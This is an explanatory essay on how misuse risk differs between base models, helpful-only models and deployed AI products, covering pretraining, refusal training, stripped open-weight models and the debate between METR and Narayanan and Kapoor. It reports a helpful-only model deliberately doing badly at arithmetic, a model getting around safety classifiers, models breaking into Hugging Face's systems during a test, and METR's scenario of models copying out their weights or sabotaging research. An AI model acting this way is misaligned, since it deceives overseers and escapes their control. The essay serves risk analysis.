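# Misuse Risk from Base Models Compared with Deployed AI Products

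## What a base model is, and what is added before release

A base model is a large AI model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from text, but has had no further training. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models. Their developers then train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and release them to the public with filters, account rules and monitoring. Misuse means using a model to do harm on purpose, for instance to break into computer systems or help make a biological weapon. The worry with a finished product is that someone will get past its protections. For a base model, the questions are whether a highly capable one is already a hazard when pretraining ends, before it has been trained to refuse anything, and how misusing it would differ from misusing the product it later becomes.

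### Pretraining

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what comes next in a text. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃, …, the program lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all tokens, which is small when the model assigns the actual text a high probability. This sum does not measure whether an answer is useful or harmless.

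Most developers publish little about pretraining. One exception is the Institute of Foundation Models, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which released the pretraining data, code and hundreds of intermediate versions for a family of six models. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that the largest model has about 375 billion weights and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Pretraining gave the model most of its knowledge and took most of the computing power.

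A base model continues documents. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a harmless example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the company's GPT-3, which had no instruction training, might continue with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike explained that GPT-3 predicts what pattern the words would belong to on a random web page, and a page with that line could well be a list of similar lines. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with instruction training, replied, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". The reply added that they sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see. GPT-3 may well have had the facts for such an answer, but an answer was only one of many plausible ways to continue the page.

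That example is almost five years old, and base models have since become somewhat more like assistants. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and later training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for an intermediate phase on more specialised data, often including text formatted as instructions and replies. The largest K2-Horizon model spent about 1.9 trillion tokens on this stage, still predicting the next token, and the data included records of AI agents at work in the finished model's chat format. At the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, mixed in instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. They count all this as base-model training and publish the resulting model as Olmo 3 Base.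 So a base model of 2026 has probably been trained on many exchanges between users and assistants, and it may recognise a request more readily than GPT-3 did, although nobody has yet trained it specifically to answer one.

### What developers add

Post-training covers all the training after that point and is short by comparison. Ettinger and colleagues report that for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, pretraining, including mid-training, took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

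Most accounts begin with instruction training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company trained InstructGPT. Hired labelers wrote examples of good replies to customers' prompts and ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. It then adjusted GPT-3 to produce outputs that scored higher with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The process used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, yet the labelers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

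Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models extensively in reasoning and tool use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and notice their own mistakes. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks.) The K2 Team trained five copies of their largest model in this way, including one for search and another for tool use. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox, a closed-off computer where it can run code. A program scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five copies into one model and trained it on worked examples to fill the remaining gaps.

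Developers can build several finished models from a single base model. Ettinger and colleagues used Olmo 3 Base to make a "Think" model that reasons at length, an "Instruct" model that replies briefly, and a set of research models. They also published the base model, but not every developer does. The Chinese company Alibaba released the finished Qwen 3 32B without its base.

A model that follows instructions will also follow them for someone with bad intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that instruction training might make its models easier to misuse, and wrote that the remedy was to have them refuse certain instructions. Refusal training works much like instruction training, but with examples and rewards that favour declining. At first, models were mostly trained to refuse outright. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training the model instead to give as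 much help as it safely can, with cautions and safer alternatives. In controlled experiments, this made answers safer on dual-use questions, which have both innocent and harmful applications, and about as safe as before on plainly malicious ones. It also makes test results harder to interpret, because a safe partial answer is not a refusal. OpenAI's main measure for GPT-6 Astra is now the rate of safe completions.

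The remaining protections sit outside the model, on the provider's computers. The provider uses programs called classifiers to screen what users type and what the model writes, sets rules about who may have an account and for what, and watches for abuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the protections against chemical and biological misuse, including real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as possibly high-risk.

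Anthropic's current range shows how much these outer layers matter to the finished product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Someone who obtained a copy of the weights would not get the classifiers, account checks or monitoring. The only remaining safeguard would be the refusals built in by training, which a person with the weights can often remove.

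### Five states of one model

The same pretrained model can therefore exist in several states, and most disputes about misuse turn on which of them someone has in hand.

| State | Follows instructions? | Refuses harmful requests? | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Unreliably; it continues text | No refusal training | The developer; anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| Helpful-only | Yes | Seldom, though some refusals remain | The developer and chosen testers |
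| Safety-trained | Yes | Yes, through training alone | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Deployed product | Yes | Yes, with filters, account rules and monitoring on top | The provider; users reach it through an account |
| Stripped | Yes | Rarely | Anyone who downloads it |

An open-weight model is a model whose weights are public, and its developer cannot recall it. A stripped model is an open-weight model from which someone has removed the trained refusals. People share these under labels like "uncensored" and "abliterated".

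Much of the evidence comes from helpful-only models, which have had post-training and follow instructions, but which their developers have not trained to refuse. Developers build them mainly for testing, because testers cannot measure how much virology a model knows if it declines to discuss the subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made one from GPT-4o. The company left safety-related questions and their refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model using a reward model that favoured answering every query.

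Developers often don't have a helpful-only model from before refusal training. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, in which case they must make a helpful-only model specially. They use "pre-mitigation" for a model without safety measures and "post-mitigation" for one that has them. By their definition, a pre-mitigation model refuses nothing.

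Real helpful-only models fall short of that. Wang and colleagues note that the helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini still refused in some domains. Anthropic saw occasional refusals and weak performance from the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on a small fraction of biology tasks, though it judged the effect on its conclusions insignificant. A more systematic study, *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, by researchers from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows fellowship programmes, tested helpful-only versions of three Claude models and two publicly downloadable, altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which it also classes as helpful-only. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and most of the models went along with users who described delusions. When its instructions included a goal that a good score would have hindered, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 deliberately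 did badly at arithmetic more often than the ordinary version. Tests of such a model may understate what it can do.

In one experiment, the same team trained open base models only on harmless worked examples in mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, and some often refused harmful requests, even though the added training included nothing about refusal. The refusals most likely came from the pretraining text, which now contains many conversations with well-behaved assistants. Helpful-only models have been trained to answer requests, and often trained not to refuse them. Base models have had neither kind of training, so it is wrong to treat them as less polished helpful-only models.

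Most published tests "without safeguards" use a helpful-only model, so they are indirect evidence about base models. Anthropic ran its expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, largely on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. A worrying result in such a test means that pretraining and post-training together produced a dangerous ability that the model will use to help a user. The test can't show how much of that ability a person could get from the base model alone.

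Developers use the phrase "without safeguards" loosely. OpenAI tested the content safety of GPT-6 Astra without "system-level safeguards", meaning the outer layers, but with the refusal training still in place. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one passage of its card as having no safeguards and elsewhere as having more permissive ones. It also reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Bowen and colleagues found the same loose usage in earlier reports. Meta, for example, had described tests of its Llama models as "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests.

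Companies that sell fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own data, commonly use "base model" loosely to mean whatever model the customer starts from, which may be a finished chatbot that already refuses some requests. A claim about the safety of "base models" in that setting may not be about models that have only been pretrained.

### Uplift, elicitation and misuse

Tests of dangerous ability try to measure uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than with the means they already had, such as a search engine or a textbook. A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its experts to score uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful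 time, and 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading specialist could give. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, so even with an agreed scale, uplift depends a good deal on who is asking and what they already knew.

Evidence about what people could have done without a model also varies in strength. In another exercise for the same card, teams of biologists and AI specialists planned a defence against an invented crop disease, and seven of nine participants said that the task would have been impossible without the model. This was an estimate, because they had not tried the task without it. A controlled trial provides firmer evidence because it compares a group that has the model with one that has only the usual resources.

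Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, tools or extra training. A capable model will score low if the tester puts too little effort into this, so Bowen and colleagues warn that a safety evaluation gives only a lower bound on the possible harm. Elicitation also takes skill. When Anthropic had its own science fellows try the helpful-only Mythos 5.1, they found that they needed their expertise to ask questions that drew useful answers. Base models are harder to test because they may respond to a test question by writing more test questions, and so score badly even when they can answer correctly. In 2022, OpenAI described instruction training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. If that is right, a poor result from a base model with little elicitation is weak evidence that it lacks the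 ability.

Misuse is one way a model can be involved in harm. Another is misalignment, in which the model acts against the instructions or intentions of the people in charge of it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, the model got around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls to finish a user's task. A third is accident, in which something goes wrong although nobody intends harm and the model disobeys nobody. For example, experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that some of the doses it gave were guesses, and an honest user might rely on one. The same event can fall into any of these categories, depending on its cause. An AI agent might wipe a company's database because an employee with a grudge told it to, because it ignored an order to leave the data alone, or because of a mistyped file name. Checks on who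 holds an account might prevent the first case but would not affect the other two.

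## The view that the hazard exists as soon as the weights do

On one view, a powerful model endangers the public as soon as its weights exist, even if nobody outside the company can use it. The main statement of this view is *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Later writers have adopted the view. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), for example, cites the essay for the claim that a company's private use of its own models can pose unacceptable risks.

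METR was criticising the focus on pre-deployment testing, which means checking that a model is safe and the company is secure before the public gets access. In early 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had this focus, as did much of METR's own earlier work.

### METR's argument

The argument begins with how ordinary products are tested. Carmakers run crash tests, toy makers look for parts a child could choke on, and medical device makers run clinical trials. These products mainly endanger the customer, so testing them before sale is early enough. METR accepts that the same approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or from mass adoption.

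It argues, however, that powerful AI also creates externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision. A badly designed car threatens very few people if it never leaves the factory, but a company that merely possesses a powerful model, or uses it internally, may be putting the whole public at risk. Someone could steal the weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model, and use them to do harm. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended by sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company or persuading people to help it. METR thinks this could happen even during training. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety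 test.

METR writes that testing a model shortly before launch does little about theft and nothing about misuse by staff who have already been using it.

In a footnote, METR calls training "much less reversible" than deployment or internal use. If customers or employees misuse a model, the company can end that risk by switching off the service or ending internal use. When training stops, however, the weights remain in storage, and "absent strong security" a thief can still take them. Deleting the weights, an option METR does not discuss, would end the risk as long as nobody had made a copy. But leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a company has a strong reason to keep them.

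Its recommendations follow from the argument:

- **Earlier testing.** Developers should forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building models that their protections cannot handle. At the latest, they should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.
- **Security before scaling.** They should secure the weights they have before developing more powerful models, and monitor how their own staff and AI agents behave.
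- **Disclosure.** They should publish how they decide whether to build larger models, reveal dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. METR accepts that some details must stay private, and that keeping a model secret gives it a little protection from thieves.

The second recommendation has gained support since then. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, who gave the highest importance to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells AI security services. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment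 and the security of its weights.

METR wants developers to keep testing models before deployment. It writes that such tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It calls them "likely a necessary measure" and objects only to treating them as sufficient. It emphasizes the other measures more, partly because developers have neglected them.

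### The comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology

METR compares AI developers with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and with developers of nuclear technology. Society requires both groups to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys what they make. METR wants the same precautions for AI that could automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons, so the comparison covers only very capable models.

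*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the American rules on pathogens. Before a laboratory may possess the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, it must register with the Department of Health and Human Services, submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. These requirements apply whatever the laboratory wants the agent for and whether or not it sells anything. This is close to what METR has in mind, although the paper is about people losing control of AI and AI companies gaining too much power, and leaves misuse outside its scope.

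*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes the comparison further, likening AI chips to enriched uranium, and weights and research ideas to the secret knowledge needed to make weapons. Nobody can take back a bioweapon recipe once it is public, and they argue that the same is true of the weights of a model that could help make such weapons. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

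They also point out where the comparison fails. They think security good enough to keep out a rival superpower is implausible, because it could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They would settle for protection against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They doubt that governments could license AI as they license nuclear plants, because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up, so they suggest making developers partly liable for serious misuse instead.

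A pathogen can infect a careless technician and spread by itself, whereas weights on a disk do nothing until someone runs them. Running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the danger from the most advanced open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. In one respect, though, weights are harder to guard than uranium. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it before and after a journey, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

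The pathogen rules also rely on a list of agents that scientists already know to be dangerous. No such list exists for new models, so someone has to test them well before launch to find out which ones need this level of security.

### Safeguards as a removable layer

The view also assumes that developers add safeguards late and that anyone with the weights can remove them. If safeguards were permanent, a stolen model would still refuse to help. Many researchers, including some at AI companies, accepted this assumption in 2025 and 2026. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that people can easily remove current safeguards from a stolen or published model by fine-tuning it. They concluded that developers should estimate the worst case by testing models with no safeguards limiting their abilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that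 someone who obtains the weights could train the model to be better at harmful tasks.

More recent work on open-weight models supports this view. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, and a worst-case assessment has to consider what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues add that one person's copy with the safeguards removed can reach many users. They recommend stricter limits on dangerous abilities for models whose weights will be public. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

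Safeguards can still work well against ordinary users. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their protections before one succeeded. Amodei writes that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place. A supporter of METR's view can accept this for people who use the model through an account, since they cannot alter the weights or switch off the provider's filters, as someone who stole the weights could.

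However, all this evidence concerns finished models. A model stripped of its safety training keeps the rest of its post-training, so it is much closer to a helpful-only model than to a base model. The removable-layer premise is therefore a good reason to treat a stolen finished model as dangerous, but it does not show that the base model was dangerous before post-training.

### Misuse or misalignment, base model or finished model

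Theft and insider abuse lead to misuse, while a model that pursues its own goals is a case of misalignment. Guarding the weights well helps with both, because it makes them harder for a thief to steal or for a model to copy out of the company. The evidence for the two risks overlaps much less. The Hugging Face breach showed that models can attack a real company when nobody has asked them to, but it provides little evidence of how much a stolen base model could help a criminal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes the general point that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both.

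Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, ask companies for separate safety arguments about models that misbehave and malicious insiders. Each argument should cover whether the model or person would have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Even without the misalignment route, theft and insider abuse still support METR's case.

Delaney and colleagues slightly weaken the theft argument because they think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one already on sale, and may be harder. If so, the risk of theft begins before launch, as METR maintains, but launch does not end it. Unreleased models may still be more attractive to thieves because they are often more capable than publicly available models. Employees may also have access to helpful-only versions, which Delaney and colleagues say substantially increases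 the potential for misuse.

METR does not distinguish base models from finished ones. Its argument about insiders best fits a finished or helpful-only model, since an employee seeking help with an attack would probably choose a version that follows instructions. Its misalignment argument is mostly about AI agents, which usually have had post-training, although METR includes risks during training. Its one example of a model without safeguards is a helpful-only image generator. It also calls for testing before widespread internal use, which could still come after post-training.

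Theft and reversibility do apply to a base model. Someone can copy its weights as soon as pretraining ends. The thief would then have to make the model useful, but could leave out refusal training. Making the model useful took little work compared with pretraining for InstructGPT and Olmo 3, but it might take considerably more for a frontier model of 2026. METR's argument is strongest for a finished model that a company keeps secret. For a base model, its strength depends on how much of the dangerous ability comes from pretraining and how hard the rest is to add.

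### What would have to be true

A base model is a misuse hazard as soon as pretraining ends only if it already has the dangerous ability, someone can use that ability, and a hostile person can get access to the weights. If any of these conditions fails, the weights may still be valuable or worrying for other reasons, but they do not yet give anyone a practical means of doing harm.

METR's essay mostly assumes the first condition. It discusses "powerful" models and reports no tests by METR. There is now good evidence that some finished models meet the condition. Delaney and colleagues recount that in April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. They also warn that safety arguments based on a lack of ability are the most likely to fail over time. But Mythos Preview was a finished model,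 so the case doesn't show what a criminal could have done with its base model.

Whether someone can use the ability depends on who they are and what else they have. In CSIS's account, harm becomes feasible only once an attacker has enough resources. A model may supply some of what is missing, such as advice or computer code, but not all of it. It can explain how to enrich uranium, for instance, but it can't provide centrifuges or fissile material. A state laboratory may need only what a model can add, while a novice with the same model would still be far from able to cause harm. An attacker with a base model must also get useful work out of it or pay for more training.

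The third condition depends on the developer. Publishing the base model meets it immediately for anyone with the hardware to run it. If the weights stay private, whether the condition is met depends on how well the company guards them and whom it trusts with access. A theft might still add little to the existing risk. Delaney and colleagues would judge an internal model by whether it poses meaningfully more risk than the AI systems and other tools already available to the public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best private ones. A stolen base model would probably matter most during those months, before criminals could download something comparable.

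## The view that risk comes from how a model is used

METR treats a powerful model as a hazard in itself, much like a dangerous pathogen. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it, for what, and in what setting. Their essay predates METR's and criticizes an assumption they saw throughout the field, that safety is a property of the model itself. This assumption underlay red teaming before release, proposals to restrict open-weight models, and the search for an amount of training compute above which regulation should begin.

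### The phishing example

In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software, and could tailor them to an individual using public information. Such an email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to click a link or open an attachment. A marketing department might ask for much the same text. The harm is in the web page or the attachment, which the criminal never has to show the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

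This kind of misuse doesn't require a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break the rules it learned in training, because writing a polite, urgent email for a phisher breaks no rule. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but that wouldn't prevent this misuse.

In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they extend the example to a whole attack, from scanning social media for personal details to breaking into accounts. They argue that no single step is malicious and that only the attacker's code, which links the steps, contains the plan. That seems right for most of the steps, but the last one involves using stolen credentials, and a model could reasonably refuse to help with that. They also consider giving models more information about the user so that the models can judge intent, but reject this because it would expose private data and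 create new security risks.

### Biological weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They write that information on creating pathogens is already on the internet and that the harder steps come later: obtaining the materials, growing cells without killing them or catching an infection, and spreading the agent. They grant that AI could help with this work, as it does with almost all knowledge work. But most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

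This part of their case depends heavily on how good the models are. If a model only repeats what a search engine would find, the laboratory work remains the main obstacle. If it can also explain why an experiment failed, it gives attackers some of the practical skill they are assumed to lack. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised an OpenAI study of biological threats for testing only a few hours of information gathering, when the real question was whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

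### Defences outside the model, and the exceptions

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses have improved for two decades, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biology, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials. They admit that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society. They would keep red teaming as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, but they say it is pointless as a test of whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes.

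They apply the claim mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents and bias. They also make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used. Their main example is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they call it important to train models to refuse requests for it. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. A developer can still train its model to refuse to generate any nudes, which inconveniences legitimate users far less than refusing to write any emails would. In 2025 they added that trained refusals can hinder casual wrongdoers.

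### Marginal risk

If context matters this much, the useful question about releasing a model is how much risk the release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a way to answer it for open-weight models. An analyst first describes the threat and the likely attackers, then the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

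They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that these six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but did not on their own show an increase in risk. They also worked through two cases themselves and got opposite results.

| | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images made without consent |
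|---|---|---|
| Risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| What open models added | No known successful use by attackers | Models tuned to depict a particular person, which non-experts can use; real victims |
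| Ease of defence | Fairly good: defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems | Poor: the models run on a phone or laptop and nobody can recall them |
| Marginal risk, early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The weights cannot be recalled in either case, but this matters far more for the images than for the software flaws. The low rating for software flaws also depended on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

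### The cyber judgement in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview challenged those assumptions. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) reports in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the model found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, and turned a set of flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

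The following month Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They did not withdraw the 2024 rating, and their list of "foundational essays" in *At a glance* still includes both 2024 works. But they now write that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help, but think it can gain only a few months because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best private ones.

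Kapoor and Narayanan still favour giving defenders good tools over keeping tools from attackers. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and they became core tools of defence even though anyone could download them. They concede that such transitions were painful. For a brief period in the internet's history, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines.

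Other writers think the risk depends on who is defending. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, do not expect attackers to have a permanent advantage, but think there may be a few years of constant hacks because not every old banking or airline system will be patched in time. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, had already argued that the optimistic case may hold for well-equipped companies but does not hold for most, which rely on old software and have too few security staff.

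The best data so far come from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which compares the large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so the extra disclosures apparently did not help attackers. The result supports the claim that AI can strengthen defence, but it supports open release less strongly because these firms had a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public.

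Mythos also shows a problem with using marginal risk as a measure. Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, comparable in capability. A company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Compared with these models, a public release of Mythos might have added little risk. But if developers compare each new model only with last month's, the total risk can rise substantially even if no single release appears to add much. The low rating from 2024 described the open models available then and is a poor guide to the risk from open models in 2026.

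### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, responded to the 2024 essay within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), agreeing with a number of its points but not with its title. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, that deciding which takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) later took a similar view in *Position*. They describe three places to restrict what a model can do: its training data, its weights and internal representations, and the filters around it once it is in use.

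The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions and O'Keefe accepts that many defences belong elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that when a harmful project consists of requests that honest people also make, refusal training cannot stop it without also turning honest people away. Refusals are worth having where few honest people make similar requests, as their exceptions show, because few honest people are then turned away.

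The argument applies to refusals but doesn't extend to abilities. The phishing example works because almost any model can write an email and the skill is harmless by itself. But a criminal can use a model to find a serious flaw in an operating system only if the model is able to find one, whatever the context, and a model with that ability may give attackers something new. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this point when they ask for early warning of new offensive abilities. A model's abilities therefore affect how much harm is possible, even if they don't determine whether harm will follow. In a second post, O'Keefe argued that widespread access to a technology that favours defence can still increase risk. A hospital with unpatched computers, for example, gains little from a tool that helps defenders on average.

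### What this implies for base models

Narayanan and Kapoor do not treat base models as a separate case in the 2024 essay, but their reasoning implies that if harm depends on context, a base model is the same kind of hazard as the product its developer later builds from it. The base model lacks refusals, but refusals would not have stopped the phisher. The two differ mainly in convenience, the cost of running and adapting them, and whether anyone can monitor their use.

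The last difference may matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor count monitoring as a notable potential advantage of models that stay on a provider's computers. Investigators can look at hundreds of queries from one account instead of judging each alone, and can treat an attack that has already happened as evidence of intent. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter people. Wybitul (2025) suggests that providers could also check a user's institution or identity before releasing some kinds of answer. This would supply context that is hard to fake, but only a provider that controls access can do it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models by default cannot see how people use the models, although companies that host them could do some monitoring.

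On this view, the important distinction is between a model that people access through someone else's computers and one they run themselves. A base model behind monitored accounts could be less dangerous than a finished chatbot on a criminal's own machine. The end of pretraining would have no special importance, although METR's concern about theft would remain. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the strongest safeguards on finished products offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

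Sexual images fit this account less well, because much of the added risk came from people who further trained open image models to depict particular individuals. Someone with a base model's weights, and the skill and computing power to train it further, could likewise add abilities that the provider of a finished product would not let a customer add, so for them the base model and the product differ in more than convenience.

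### Measuring people instead of models

If harm depends on the user and the setting, testing the model alone misses much of what matters. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason that uplift, the increase in what people can do with a model's help, should become a core measure of safety. Benchmarks score a model's answers in isolation. Red teaming usually ends when harmful text appears, without showing whether anyone could act on it or could have found the same thing with a search engine.

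They recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their main measure is the ratio

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it).

A U of 1 means no gain, and a U of 5 means that people did five times as well with the model. If nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which they would treat as a signal for the closest scrutiny. The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the starting success rate, so a rise from 1% to 2% gets the same score as a rise from 40% to 80%.

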